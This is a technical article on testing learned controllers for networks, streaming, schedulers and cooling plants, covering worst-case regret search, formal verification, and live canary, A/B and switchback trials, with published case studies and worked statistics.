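A controller can do well on average and still fail badly in uncommon conditions. Suppose a new controller that sets how fast servers send data achieves 5% more throughput than the one in charge in ordinary hours, but 94% less when the link occasionally loses packets. Its average is still higher as long as lossy hours make up less than about 5% of the total, or about 1.2 hours a day. If they make up only 1%, a test on 30 randomly chosen hours has a 74% chance of including none of them.

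The 94% comes from a real comparison between Sage, a learned controller of sending rates, and BBR, a hand-written rule, reported in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026). On a fast link with intermittent packet loss, BBR kept the link almost full, while Sage slowed down sharply after each loss. On ordinary traces, Sage's average score was within 1.7% of the best conventional rule's. The team, at Princeton University, built a tool called REGUARD to search for conditions like those on the lossy link. Other researchers use formal verification to try to prove that a policy never does a particular thing.

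### Low reward and regret

The obvious way to look for failures is to search for the conditions in which the candidate earns the lowest reward. These made-up scores show why that can mislead:

| Condition | Candidate | Best ordinary rule | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link almost dead | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Fast link with occasional loss | 30 | 90 | 60 |

A search for low reward picks the dead link, where every controller does badly and replacing the candidate would hardly help. A search for high regret picks the second condition, where the candidate wastes most of what the link offers. For a scenario e, meaning a sequence of conditions such as the bandwidth in each interval, the regret of the candidate π is

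R(e) = J(π*_e; e) − J(π; e),

where J is the expected total reward and π*_e is the reference policy that does best in that scenario. REGUARD looks for the scenario with the largest R(e):

1. Engineers define the feasible scenarios, for example by setting a maximum bandwidth, a maximum packet loss or a limit on how fast jobs arrive.
2. A second reinforcement-learning program, the solver, builds a scenario step by step. At each step it observes the state of the system and sets the next condition.
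3. The candidate and the reference policies run under exactly the same conditions, each in its own copy of the emulator or simulator.
4. The solver receives the gap between the best reference and the candidate as its reward, so it learns to build scenarios with larger gaps.

Running separate copies avoids the bias of replayed traces.

Nobody can compute the best policy for every scenario, so REGUARD uses a portfolio of ordinary rules and takes whichever scores highest in each scenario. For Sage, the portfolio contains BBR and two older rules, Cubic and NewReno. This choice benefits from hindsight, since an operator cannot know in advance which of the three will suit the next hour. An operator who already runs BBR could put only BBR in the portfolio, and the search would then look for the conditions in which switching to the candidate would do the most harm.

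### What the lower bound certifies

Hè and colleagues prove that the scenario ẽ found by the search satisfies

R(ẽ) ≥ max R(e) − ε − δ(e*),

where the maximum is over all feasible scenarios and e* is the worst of them. The term ε is the amount by which the solver falls short of the largest gap it could have found with its portfolio. The term δ(e*) is the amount by which the portfolio falls short of the best reference in the worst scenario.

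If the search finds a scenario with a gap of 40 points, the worst-case regret is at least 40. If ε were 5 and δ(e*) were 10, the worst case could be at most 55. But the theorem doesn't supply these two numbers, and measuring ε would require already knowing the largest possible gap. In practice, an operator can rely on the lower bound of 40 but not on the upper bound of 55. Hè and colleagues say that the result is conditional and that no particular solver is guaranteed to get close to the maximum.

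Even the 40 holds only in the emulator or simulator that produced it. It also gives no information about how often the scenario occurs or about conditions the engineers ruled out in the first step.

### Gaps in three learned controllers

The team tested Sage and two other controllers, Pensieve and Park. Pensieve chooses the quality of each short piece of a streamed video. Park is a load balancer that assigns jobs to servers, which makes it the most similar of the three to the controllers in a cloud service. The reference for Park was the best of three simple rules, which send each job to the server that would finish it first, the server with the shortest queue, or the fastest server.

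| Controller | Mean gap on ordinary traces | Largest mean gap found by another method | Mean gap found by REGUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve (logarithm of score gap) | 1.09 | 4.00 | 4.84 |
| Sage | 1.7% | 40.7% | 63.8% |
| Park | 0.3% | 7.1% | 43.5% |

Hè and colleagues summarize the results as performance losses of 43–64%. That range matches the results for Park and Sage, but the result for Pensieve is a logarithm and does not translate into a percentage.

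Pensieve's gap is also harder to interpret because its reference, unlike an ordinary rule, uses future bandwidths. REGUARD tries every sequence of quality choices for the next few pieces of video with those bandwidths and picks the best. Some of the gap is unavoidable because no real controller can lower the quality just before an unforeseeable drop in bandwidth.

The size of the gap raises another doubt. The published ratios imply a base-10 logarithm, so 4.84 means a gap of about 69,000 points. Each second of stalling lowers the score by 4.3 points. If the score covers a single video of 48 four-second pieces, which lasts just over three minutes, Pensieve stalled for about four hours longer than the reference. That could only happen on a connection that barely works. A search guided by regret can therefore also end up in extreme conditions if the reward has no lower limit and the engineers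 allow such connections.

For Pensieve and Sage, random testing came second to REGUARD, ahead of three more elaborate search methods. On Sage, it found a gap nearly two-thirds as large as REGUARD's. An operator could start with random conditions, which take little work to set up, and build a directed search later. On Park, though, the gap REGUARD found was six times as large as the next-best method's.

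Hand-written rules also perform badly under some conditions. *AdvNet* (2026) searched for bad network conditions for 17 versions of TCP in the Linux kernel and found them in 448 of 544 tests. An operator who searches only for the candidate's failures will probably find some and may wrongly conclude that the incumbent is safer. A fair comparison also needs a search for the incumbent's failures.

### Override rules

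REGUARD also uses the scenarios it finds to correct the candidate controller without retraining it. Where the gap is large, it compares the candidate's decisions with the better reference's and labels the states in which the candidate was too aggressive or too cautious. A program then turns the labels into if-then rules based on what the controller observes.

Park shows what such a rule can fix. In one scenario, a few large jobs arrived, followed by many small ones. Park sent 97.3% of the small jobs to slow servers, while the best simple rule sent 81.1% of them to idle fast servers. One of the learned rules marks a decision as risky if

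- the arriving job is small,
- slow server 1 has more work than the least busy server,
- fast server 9 would still be lightly loaded after taking the job, and
- the load is uneven across the servers.

The thresholds for "small" and "lightly loaded" come from ordinary traffic. When the rule applies, further rules determine which servers Park may use, and Park's own network chooses the one it ranks highest. When no rule applies, Park acts as before. For Sage, a matching rule moves the sending rate up or down by a fixed step.

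The first set of rules removed 85.0% of the gap for Pensieve, 80.0% for Sage and 79.1% for Park. These rules also slightly improved performance on ordinary traces, while retraining often worsened it. In the worst case, retraining made Sage's gap on ordinary traces about 15 times as large. Retraining changes weights that the network uses in every state, whereas a rule affects only the states it describes.

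The team then ran the search again on the protected controllers and learned new rules from the failures it found. After three rounds, the largest gaps the search could find averaged 3.8% for Sage and 2.4% for Park. Park's starting point in this experiment was 33.5%, not 43.5%, and Hè and colleagues do not explain the difference. This test is stronger than replaying the old failures because the solver searched with the rules in place, but it shows only that one solver found no larger gaps. The rules were also less effective against some conditions found by other search methods, removing only 22% of Pensieve's gap in one case.

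Override rules can change a controller's decisions, so an operator would need to repeat earlier tests with the rules in place. Checking the rules also increased the computing time of Sage, which makes a decision every 10 milliseconds, from 41% of that interval to between 48% and 50%.

### Proving something about a neural network

Formal verification tests the network against a forbidden behavior instead of a reward. An engineer writes the network and the forbidden behavior as mathematical constraints, and a program called a solver looks for an input in the allowed range that satisfies all of them. Any input it finds is a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the network cannot behave that way for any input in that range.

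Most of these solvers work with networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, z). Take a tiny autoscaler with one such unit, where x is processor use between 0% and 100%:

h = max(0, x − 70)

y = 0.1h − 1.5

The autoscaler removes a copy of the service whenever y is negative. The engineer wants it never to do so at 80% or more, so the forbidden combination is x ≥ 80 and y < 0. A ReLU has only two cases, and the solver checks both:

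- If the unit is off, then x ≤ 70, which contradicts x ≥ 80.
- If the unit is on, then h = x − 70 and y = 0.1x − 8.5. This is negative whenever x < 85, so every value from 80 up to 85 is a counterexample. At x = 82, for instance, y = −0.3 and the autoscaler removes a copy.

Suppose further training changes the 1.5 to 0.9. With the unit on, y = 0.1x − 7.9, which is negative only when x < 79. Both cases now contradict x ≥ 80, so the property holds for every value between 80% and 100%.

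This method is hard to scale because a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. The five-action autoscaler from the first section has 512 hidden units, which would give about 10¹⁵⁴ combinations if they are all ReLUs. Solvers avoid most of them by first calculating the range of each unit. In the example, the unit is always on when x ≥ 80, so the solver can skip the case where it is off. Learned controllers for computer systems are also small by the standards of modern AI, so they are among the better targets for this method.

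### whiRL and repeated decisions

Each decision a controller makes affects what it observes next. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, accounted for this with a tool called whiRL. To examine k decisions, whiRL joins k copies of the network and adds constraints on how one observation can follow another. The solver then searches for a sequence that breaks the required property. The team checked Pensieve, the job scheduler DeepRM and Aurora, another learned controller of sending rates.

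| Controller | Required behavior | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Does not stay at one rate forever in excellent conditions | No violation within 10 steps |
| Aurora | Eventually speeds up in excellent conditions | Violated by a two-step loop |
| Aurora | Slows down when half or more of its packets fail to arrive | Violated in one step |
| Aurora | Eventually slows down if such losses continue | No violation within 8 steps, no answer for 9 or 10 |
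| Pensieve | Does not show a whole short video at the lowest quality when downloads are fast | Violated at every length tested |
| Pensieve | Eventually drops to the lowest quality when downloads are slow | No violation within 8 steps |
| DeepRM | Four properties about starting jobs when there is room and waiting when there is none | Three violated, one proved |

In the two-step loop, Aurora kept lowering its rate on a perfect connection until it reached the minimum, and stayed there. Eliyahu and colleagues warn against reading too much into such failures, because they had to retrain variants of the controllers to suit the solver and because some of the original systems include manual checks that override the network.

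The results marked "no violation" cover only the number of steps the solver examined, and a failure could take more. For the fourth Aurora property, checking seven or eight steps took hours, and checking nine exceeded the 24-hour limit.

In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) removed this limit for some properties by using a method called k-induction. In about four and a half hours, the solver proved that Aurora cannot go five steps in a row under heavy losses without slowing down. Because the proof covers every starting state, the result holds however long Aurora runs.

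The same team proved within seconds that Aurora eventually speeds up in excellent conditions, but whiRL had found that Aurora violates this property. The two results can't both be true of the same network and encoding. The two tests may have used differently trained versions of Aurora. A proof applies to only one set of weights, so it no longer holds automatically after the operator retrains the network.

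Amir and colleagues also found a more general explanation for DeepRM's failures. When the queue contains five identical jobs, the network always ranks starting the second job above waiting, however busy the cluster is. Mao and colleagues designed DeepRM so that trying to start a job that does not fit has the same effect as waiting. On a full cluster, this ranking may therefore make no difference, so an engineer still has to judge whether a rule violation found by a solver matters.

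*Scalable Verification of GNN-based Job Schedulers* (2022) describes a tool that checks whether Decima, the scheduler for data-processing jobs, is strategy-proof, meaning that users cannot get better treatment by misreporting their jobs. A regret search over ordinary workloads would probably not test for this.

### Proofs during training

When a proof fails, a yes-or-no answer gives the training program little guidance. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), later published as Canopy, therefore measures how far the network is from satisfying the property by calculating a range that contains every possible output and comparing it with the allowed range.

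In the tiny autoscaler, processor use between 80 and 100 gives h between 10 and 30, and y between −0.5 and 1.5. The property requires y to be at least 0, so the lower end of the range falls short by 0.5. Canopy would include this shortfall in the training reward. Changing the constant subtracted in y from 1.5 to 1.4 would reduce the shortfall to 0.4, which would improve the reward even though the property still fails. With a constant of 0.9, y ranges from 0.1 to 2.1 and the property is certain to hold. Like DeepPoly in VMware's checks, the method may fail to certify a larger network that is safe.

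Yang and colleagues applied this method to Orca, a learned controller that adjusts the sending limit set by Cubic, a standard congestion-control algorithm. Orca can cut that limit to a quarter or raise it fourfold. In one test, the connection had spare capacity and Cubic set a limit above 100, but Orca repeatedly cut it below 50. Random errors of up to 5% in the measured delay could also make Orca leave much of the link's capacity unused.

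The controller trained with the new method had a 95th-percentile queueing delay up to 78% lower than Orca's, with similar bandwidth use. This best-case result suggests that making behavior provable need not reduce performance. The certificates cover large parts of the input space, but not all of it.

### Newer proofs for resource controllers

Earlier tools mostly checked behavior around individual states an engineer had picked. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) checks whole ranges of states. Its tool, diffRL, gives two copies of a network slightly different inputs and uses a solver to determine whether the outputs can differ by more than an allowed amount.

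For the autoscaler with actions from −2 to +2, an engineer might require that a tiny change in the input never changes the action by more than two. The forbidden pairs are −2 and +1, −2 and +2, and −1 and +2. Either copy could produce either action in a pair, so the solver must check six cases. If none of them is possible, the property holds throughout the range.

One of the controllers tested, CMARS, divides a mobile network's radio capacity among groups of users. In one nearly idle state, it gave a group three of the 30 units of capacity. Changing the inputs by no more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised this to 29. Ordinary measurement error could cause such a jump, and an average over normal traffic might never reveal it.

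The solvers left many questions unanswered within the ten-minute limit, especially when the test covered the full range of inputs. For Pensieve, they answered most questions when each input stayed within the middle 60% to 80% of its range. A controller has usually had the least training on extreme values, so an operator most needs proofs that cover them, but those proofs are also the hardest to obtain.

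Smaller networks are easier to verify. Two versions of Pensieve, with about 27,000 and 103,000 parameters, earned nearly the same reward, but the solver left about 45% fewer questions unanswered for the smaller one. The five-action autoscaler is between them in size, with about 69,000 parameters, so a solver could probably prove some useful properties of it but not all.

There are still few published proofs for cloud controllers. DeepRM and Decima are schedulers, and the VMware controllers that Chakravarthy and colleagues checked adjust data center resources. None of the tools above has a cloud autoscaler among its test cases.

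### Can anyone verify the whole loop?

Hè and colleagues argue that formal verification is impractical for a controller like Sage. A proof about its throughput would need a mathematical model of the neural network, the Linux kernel's packet timing, the queues and a changing link over hundreds of round trips. REGUARD doesn't need such a model because it runs the software.

Verification researchers reply that many useful properties don't require an exact model. Zangooei and colleagues point out that a proof for every input in a range covers every state that produces such an input, however the system reached that state. For sequences of decisions, whiRL can let the modeled environment respond in more ways than a real one would, so if no failure is possible in the model, none is possible in the real system.

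The drawback is that a solver can raise false alarms about states that never occur. For example, it might report that an autoscaler removes copies at 95% processor use when no requests are arriving. An engineer who considers that state impossible can exclude it with another constraint. But if a faulty program can use up the processor without any requests, the state can occur, and excluding it makes the proof unsafe to rely on.

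The two sides are mostly discussing different properties. "Never remove a copy at 80% processor use or more" restricts the controller's action, so a solver can check it without a model of how the service behaves. "Keep response times below 500 milliseconds" restricts the result. This can't be proved with a very permissive model, which would include environments where every request takes a minute, and an accurate model would be as complicated as Hè and colleagues say. A search is therefore currently the more practical way to find bad results, such as Sage's 94% loss of throughput.

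A search can never show that there are no failures. If 1,000 randomly drawn hours of realistic conditions contain none, an operator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of such hours would cause one. A directed search like REGUARD's is better at finding rare failures, but it can't support even that claim, because its scenarios are not a random sample. When it finds nothing, the operator can't tell whether the controller is safe or the solver got stuck.

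A proof rules out only the kinds of failure that someone thought to specify. The search found Park's bias toward slow servers because it needed only a score, not a description of the mistake. A proof about the neural network also doesn't cover the software around it. *AdvNet* ran real code and found a rare bug in the Linux kernel that makes TCP stop sending packets.

Both methods can miss behavior that depends on details their models leave out. *Toward Formally Verifying Congestion Control Behavior* (Arun, Arashloo and colleagues, 2021) notes that congestion control, the task Sage and Aurora perform, has produced many surprising behaviors on real networks that never appeared in simulation.

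The methods also complement each other. Once a search has exposed Park's mistake, an engineer can specify it as a forbidden behavior and use a solver to check whether the repaired controller can still produce it. REGUARD's override rules are simple comparisons with thresholds, which solvers handle well, and Eliyahu and colleagues expected that whiRL could include such rules in its checks. The proof would then cover both the network and its rules.

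A proved violation of a hard limit is a reason to reject the candidate or restrict what it can do, provided the state that causes it can really occur. High regret in one scenario is harder to act on, since the search measures how much the candidate can lose but not how often. The operator can use the incumbent's traces to estimate how often the scenario occurs. If packet loss like that in Sage's worst case occurs for one hour a month, the candidate may still be worth using with an override rule for lossy links. If it occurs every evening, the operator should keep BBR until the candidate can handle it.

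## Trials on live systems

Simulators, regret searches and proofs all depend on someone's model of the system or on the conditions someone allowed. Sooner or later, an operator has to find out how the candidate handles real traffic, real delays and real failures. The usual approach has four steps, each of which gives the candidate more influence:

1. In shadow mode, the candidate receives live data and makes decisions, but the software only logs them.
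2. In a canary release, the candidate controls a small part of the system, such as one cluster in a hundred.
3. In a randomized comparison, chance decides what each controller gets. An A/B test divides requests, users or clusters between the two controllers, while a switchback gives each of them the whole system in turn.
4. In full control, the candidate runs everything, with a fallback ready to take over.

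### What shadow mode misses

Shadow mode finds faults that don't depend on the effects of the candidate's actions, such as a crash when a sensor reading is missing, a decision that takes 20 seconds when one is due every 15, or a request for a negative number of servers. The log also shows how often the two controllers choose different actions. With a 15-second step, a candidate that differs from the incumbent 3% of the time does so about 170 times a day, which is few enough for an engineer to review.

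In shadow mode, the candidate's actions never affect the system, so their later effects don't appear in the log. Suppose four copies of a service are running at 60% processor use. The candidate would remove one, but the incumbent keeps all four. If the candidate were in charge, the remaining three copies would have to carry the same load at 80%. In shadow mode, the next reading is still four copies at 60%, so however long the test runs, it can't show how the candidate would handle the busier state it would have created.

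Shadow mode can also make a good controller look bad. Suppose the load is 90%, the candidate requests two more copies and the incumbent adds none. The next reading is still 90%, so the candidate requests two more, and after a minute it has requested eight. If it had been controlling the service, it might have stopped after the first two. An engineer could feed the candidate simulated readings that account for the extra copies, but that would turn the test back into a simulation.

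### What a canary can catch

A canary release is the first step in which the candidate's decisions affect the live system, and the operator limits how many customers they affect. It is good at catching large faults quickly. If the candidate triples the number of failed requests in its cluster, the operator sees this within minutes and can return the cluster to the existing controller.

A canary trial on a single cluster is poor at measuring small differences between controllers. The cluster may have newer machines or less demanding customers than the rest, so a 2% difference in cost may have nothing to do with the controller. Comparing the cluster with its own past results helps, as long as its workload hasn't changed. A short canary trial also misses faults that need time or a rare event to appear, such as a slow build-up of unfinished jobs or a failure under end-of-month traffic.

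Some faults appear only when the candidate controller runs most of the system, so a trial that gives it a small share won't reveal them, however many requests the trial includes.

### When both controllers share servers

An A/B test assumes that what happens to one group does not affect the other. Statisticians call a breach of this assumption interference, and it is hard to avoid when two controllers use the same machines.

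Take two servers, A and B, which can complete 12 and 10 requests a second, and traffic of ten requests a second. The incumbent splits its requests evenly. The candidate sends all of its requests to A because A is faster. The queueing formula from the first section gives these mean response times:

| Share of traffic under the candidate | Load on A | Load on B | Incumbent's requests | Candidate's requests |
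|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 per second | 5 per second | 0.171 s | – |
| 10% | 5.5 per second | 4.5 per second | 0.168 s | 0.154 s |
| 100% | 10 per second | 0 per second | – | 0.500 s |

In a trial with 10% of the traffic, the candidate looks 8% faster than the incumbent, but in full control it takes almost three times as long. Random assignment doesn't help, because the two groups of requests are already comparable. The trial measures the candidate's performance while server B still handles 45% of the traffic. This is the same mistake as in the Nginx estimates of Lecuyer and colleagues, but with live measurements.

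A candidate can also look better in a trial by making the incumbent perform worse. For example, if two autoscalers share a pool of spare servers and the candidate claims servers a minute before each surge, the incumbent finds the pool empty and misses its SLOs. The difference in their results then overstates the benefit of switching, because once every service uses the candidate, they all claim servers early and compete with each other.

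One remedy is to assign whole clusters at random, with a separate pool of machines for each. This requires many clusters, because chance differences between six or eight of them can easily hide a modest improvement.

A switchback needs only one system. Every request goes through the same controller at any given time, so in the example above, the candidate's turns would show the half-second responses. But a bad candidate affects every customer during its turns. Each controller also inherits the state the other left, such as a backlog, a full cache or a cold building. The operator therefore has to discard the data from the period after each handover and make each turn long enough to leave usable data. Turns of a few minutes may suit routing, while cooling probably needs most of a day. Randomizing the order also helps, because with strict hourly alternation, a backup that runs every two hours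 would always fall in the same controller's turn.

### How long a trial has to run

Suppose the incumbent misses its SLO in a share p₁ of intervals and the candidate in a share p₂. A standard formula gives the number of independent observations that each controller needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the controllers are equally good. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a fall from 1.0% to 0.9%, the sum in the square brackets is 0.0099 + 0.0089 and the denominator is 0.001², so n is about 148,000.

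At one observation every 15 seconds, that is 26 days per controller. But missed SLOs come in clusters, since a service that is overloaded now will probably still be overloaded in 15 seconds. If each five-minute stretch is effectively a single observation, a day contains 288 of them instead of 5,760:

| Change in missed SLOs | Independent observations per controller | Days per controller at 288 a day |
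|---|---|---|
| 1.0% to 5.0% | 280 | 1 |
| 1.0% to 0.5% | 4,700 | 16 |
| 1.0% to 0.9% | 148,000 | 513 |

A canary on one cluster can show within a day that a new controller is disastrous, but would need almost a year and a half to confirm a 10% improvement. A switchback on the same cluster would take twice as long, nearly three years, because the controllers take turns. Only an operator with dozens of similar clusters can measure such a difference within a month.

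The same arithmetic applies to a candidate meant to save money, because the operator still has to check that service quality hasn't become worse. Detecting a rise from 1.0% to 1.1% takes about 163,000 observations. Looking at the results early and stopping as soon as they seem significant increases the chance of a false alarm, from 5% to about 14% with five evenly spaced looks.

Rare failures are even harder to test for. If the chance of an outage on any day is q, the chance of 90 days without one is (1 − q)⁹⁰. This falls to 5% at q = 3.3%, so after a 90-day trial without an outage, the operator can say with 95% confidence only that outages happen on fewer than about one day in 30. Dividing three by the number of outage-free days gives approximately the same limit. Showing that there is less than one outage a year therefore takes about 1,095 days without any. Ten clusters could supply those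 days in under four months if their outages were independent, but the extra clusters add much less evidence if a fault in the policy could hit all ten at once.

### Puffer's randomized trial

Video streaming has little of the interference described above, because most viewers have their own connection and one viewer's picture quality hardly affects another's. Researchers at Stanford University took advantage of this in one of the largest public trials of learned controllers. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) reports on Puffer, the free television site whose data CausalSim used. The site randomly assigned an algorithm to each visit, and viewers didn't know which one they had. The main trial ran for about eight months in 2019 and covered 637,189 streams, totaling 13.1 years of video.

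Pensieve, the learned controller from the previous section, was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. BBA, the simplest controller it was compared with, chooses the best picture quality that the amount of video already downloaded allows. MPC and RobustMPC predict the download speed from the last five measurements and plan several pieces of video ahead. Fugu plans in the same way, but it predicts how long each piece will take to arrive with a neural network, which was trained by supervised learning on Puffer's own records.

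| Controller | Time stalled | Picture quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |
| MPC | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
| BBA | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
| RobustMPC | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |

Pensieve stalled slightly less than BBA, but the difference was within the margin of error, and its picture was worse. Part of the quality gap may be due to the test rather than the method. The team could not make Pensieve optimize the quality measure in the table, so it maximized the amount of data per second instead, while the other four had information on the quality of every version of the video they could send. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that Pensieve might do better with this information. To help it perform well, they asked its designers for advice, trained six versions of it and used the best.

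*Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2019), a preprint of the same study, reports a more direct test of training in an artificial environment. The team built an emulator that ran the real video software over artificial connections whose speeds followed recorded traces. In the emulator, Pensieve stalled least and MPC had the best picture. On the real site, MPC stalled more than BBA. The team also trained a version of Fugu on data from the emulator and gave it to real viewers. This version did far worse than every other controller. The same design did very well when trained on real viewers' data, so the failure must have come from the emulator.

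More realistic traces may not be enough to fix this. In the 2020 paper, the team retrained one of the existing algorithms on speeds recorded on Puffer, and the algorithm's results hardly changed. This result is consistent with the bias in replayed traces that CausalSim revealed.

The Puffer trial also shows that a live comparison can take a lot of data, because only 4% of streams stalled and a few very long sessions weigh heavily in the averages. Even with at least two and a half years of video per controller, the margin of error on the time stalled was between ±13% and ±21%. Halving it would take roughly four times the data, or ten years of video per controller. Earlier papers had claimed gains of 10–15% or 12–25% from traces or from live tests lasting hours or days. A trial of a Pensieve-like controller on 30 million streams at Facebook found 1.6% more data per second, but no detectable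 change in stalling.

Failing to find a difference between controllers is weak evidence that they perform equally well when the trial is small. In August 2019 the team compared a Fugu that retrained every day with versions that had last trained between February and May, and found no clear difference in performance. This offers some reassurance to an operator worried about workload shift, but the older versions could still have been noticeably worse. Each version had only 106 to 131 days of video, and the team estimated that even a year of video per controller is too little to detect a 20% change in stalling.

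Results can also change between drafts. According to the preprint, viewers who got Fugu stayed 10–20% longer than the others. In the final paper, the figure was 5–9%, after the team had collected more months of data and a new member had fixed bugs in the analysis software. In both versions, the effect came entirely from people who watched for hours, and the team could not explain it.

### A chiller plant on alternate days

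A building usually has one chiller plant, so two controllers can't run it side by side. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two switchbacks by a team from DeepMind, Google and the cooling equipment maker Trane. Google had already used a similar algorithm in its data centers, but neither of these trials was at a data center. One was at a university plant that cools several campus buildings, and the other was at a plant serving a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

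Every five minutes, the learned controller read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and which machines to run, to minimize the whole plant's electricity use. The existing controller, from Trane, was a set of rules written by engineers. The team had tuned those rules while preparing the sites, so they were probably harder to beat than the rules in an average building.

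The two controllers alternated daily for three months at each site. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran once on every day of the week over two weeks. The team discarded the first two hours after each handover, grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling demand, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept within the building managers' limits about as well as the rule-based controller did.

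An illustrative calculation suggests that these savings are unlikely to be due to chance alone. If energy use still varied by 10% from day to day after the sorting, 45 days per controller would give a margin of error of about ±4 percentage points. It is less clear whether the savings would last all year, because both trials took place between warm and cool seasons, and the gains were largest in cool weather and at low load. On hot, busy days the machines run close to their maximum, so the controller has few useful choices.

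The policy also changed during the trial. The controller retrained every day on all the data so far and sometimes took actions with uncertain outcomes, while engineers fixed software. The savings grew over time, which could be due to learning, the software fixes or cooler weather. The results are therefore evidence for the continually retrained controller and the engineers' work together. An operator who wants to freeze the policy after the trial, as with the Rossi autoscaler in the simulator tests, can't assume the same savings.

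Luo and colleagues also had to work with historical data from an incumbent controller, Trane's rules, that had kept many settings constant. Models trained on this data often predicted energy use from the weather and the load alone. Such a model can have a low prediction error and still be useless for choosing a setting. The team caught this by checking each model against engineers' expectations, such as how energy use should change when the chilled water is half a degree Fahrenheit warmer. They then chose to train on the more varied data from the learned controller.

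### Two server rooms in a working data center

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested a controller in two server rooms of a large commercial data center in China. Each room has 10 or 11 air-cooling units, which blow air over pipes of cold water. The existing controller was the units' default PID control, a standard method in which each unit adjusts its cooling based on its current temperature error, the error accumulated over time and how fast the error is changing. The learned policy sets the fan speeds and water valves of several units together. It was trained only on historical data, without a simulator.

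Temperature violations were unacceptable in the data center, so the team compared its method with others on a separate test installation with 22 servers and one cooling unit. Two other learned controllers saved energy there but let the air get too warm, while the team's own kept it within the limit. In the commercial rooms, the operator expanded the policy's control in stages, as in a canary release, from four units to six and then to all of them as the results came in.

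The measure was the electricity use of the air-cooling units as a percentage of the servers' electricity use:

| Controller (2024) | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Default control, May 5–6 | 4.3–4.4% | 6.0% |
| Learned policy on four or six units, May 7–9 | 3.6–3.7% | 5.2% |
| Learned policy on all units, September 23–29 | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Learned policy on all units, November 11–12 (Room A) or October 30–November 1 (Room B) | 3.4% | 4.9% |

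Zhan and colleagues summarize these results as energy savings of 14–21% over more than 2,000 hours of operation. The design is weaker than the switchback at the university. The figures for default control come from 14 daytime hours in each room. The team picked periods with similar server loads instead of randomly assigning periods to each controller, and the largest savings come from comparing May with October or November. Colder incoming water in autumn would have reduced the fans' work under any controller.

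A longer test in Room B ran the policy on four units for two weeks in June, then the default control for the next two weeks. The policy used less energy at every level of server load, so the results of the short tests are unlikely to have been due to chance. But the longer test switched controllers only once, so any other change at the start of July could be mistaken for an effect of the controller.

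The choice of measure matters more, in my reckoning of the numbers, than the choice of dates.

The policy saved energy by slowing the fans and opening the water valves slightly more. The table includes the fans' electricity but not the electricity used elsewhere in the building to cool the extra water. In Room A, the saving is about 1% of the servers' consumption. If the chillers and cooling towers used 30% as much electricity as the servers, a 3.4% increase in chiller and tower consumption would cancel the saving. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by counting the whole plant's electricity use. Their controller used more electricity in the cooling towers to save a larger amount in the chillers.

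Zhan and colleagues saw no temperature violations in the 2,000 hours. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one violation in about 670 hours, or roughly one a month. It could be higher, because the rule assumes independent hours and these were not fully independent.

The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that algorithms for learned cooling have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments. These two trials are among the better exceptions, but only one took place in a data center.

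### MaRCA and the claim about scale

MaRCA, a system at the Chinese retailer JD.com, decides how much computation to spend on each request for an advertisement. Choosing an ad takes several stages, which find candidates, narrow them down and rank them. More candidates and larger models tend to bring in more revenue, but also use more processor time. Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *MaRCA*, give the rule for choosing among the possible combinations a of settings in state s:

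a* = argmax [ Q(s, a) − λC(s, a) ].

Q is the expected revenue, which neural networks learn to estimate by reinforcement learning, and C is the estimated computation. λ is the weight given to computation, and a separate program raises it when it predicts heavy traffic. Suppose a thorough search earns 12 units of revenue and uses 8 units of computation, while a quick one earns 10 and uses 4. At λ = 0.4 the thorough search scores higher (12 − 0.4 × 8 = 8.8, against 8.4), but at λ = 0.8 the quick one does (6.8 against 5.6).

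The team first compared methods in a revenue simulation built from logs, then ran a four-week A/B test with five groups:

| Method | Revenue compared with fixed rules |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules from stress tests and experience | – |
| DCAF, an optimizer without reinforcement learning | +3.67% |
| RL-MPCA, an earlier reinforcement-learning system | +12.16% |
| MaRCA, adjusting λ after load changes | +14.93% |
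| MaRCA, adjusting λ from forecasts | +16.67% |

The published margins on these revenue figures are all below half a percentage point. Including DCAF in the test shows what an operator could gain without reinforcement learning. The best version of MaRCA produced about 12.5% more revenue than DCAF. After the test, JD.com gave MaRCA all of the traffic, hundreds of billions of requests a day.

The simulation ranked the methods in the same order as the live test but seems to have exaggerated the gap between them. MaRCA's learned part earned 8.7% more simulated revenue than RL-MPCA's. In the live test, the version of MaRCA that adjusts λ similarly to RL-MPCA earned only 2.5% more. The simulator's true revenue figures came from a model that had also been trained on the test data, which may have inflated some methods' results.

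Interference could have affected the live figures too, because advertisers have limited budgets. If one group of requests spends an advertiser's budget faster, less is left for the other groups, and the difference between them grows. This effect disappears once MaRCA handles every request. Jiang and colleagues do not describe separate budgets or separate machines for the five groups, so the 16.67% figure may overstate what JD.com gained from the full switch.

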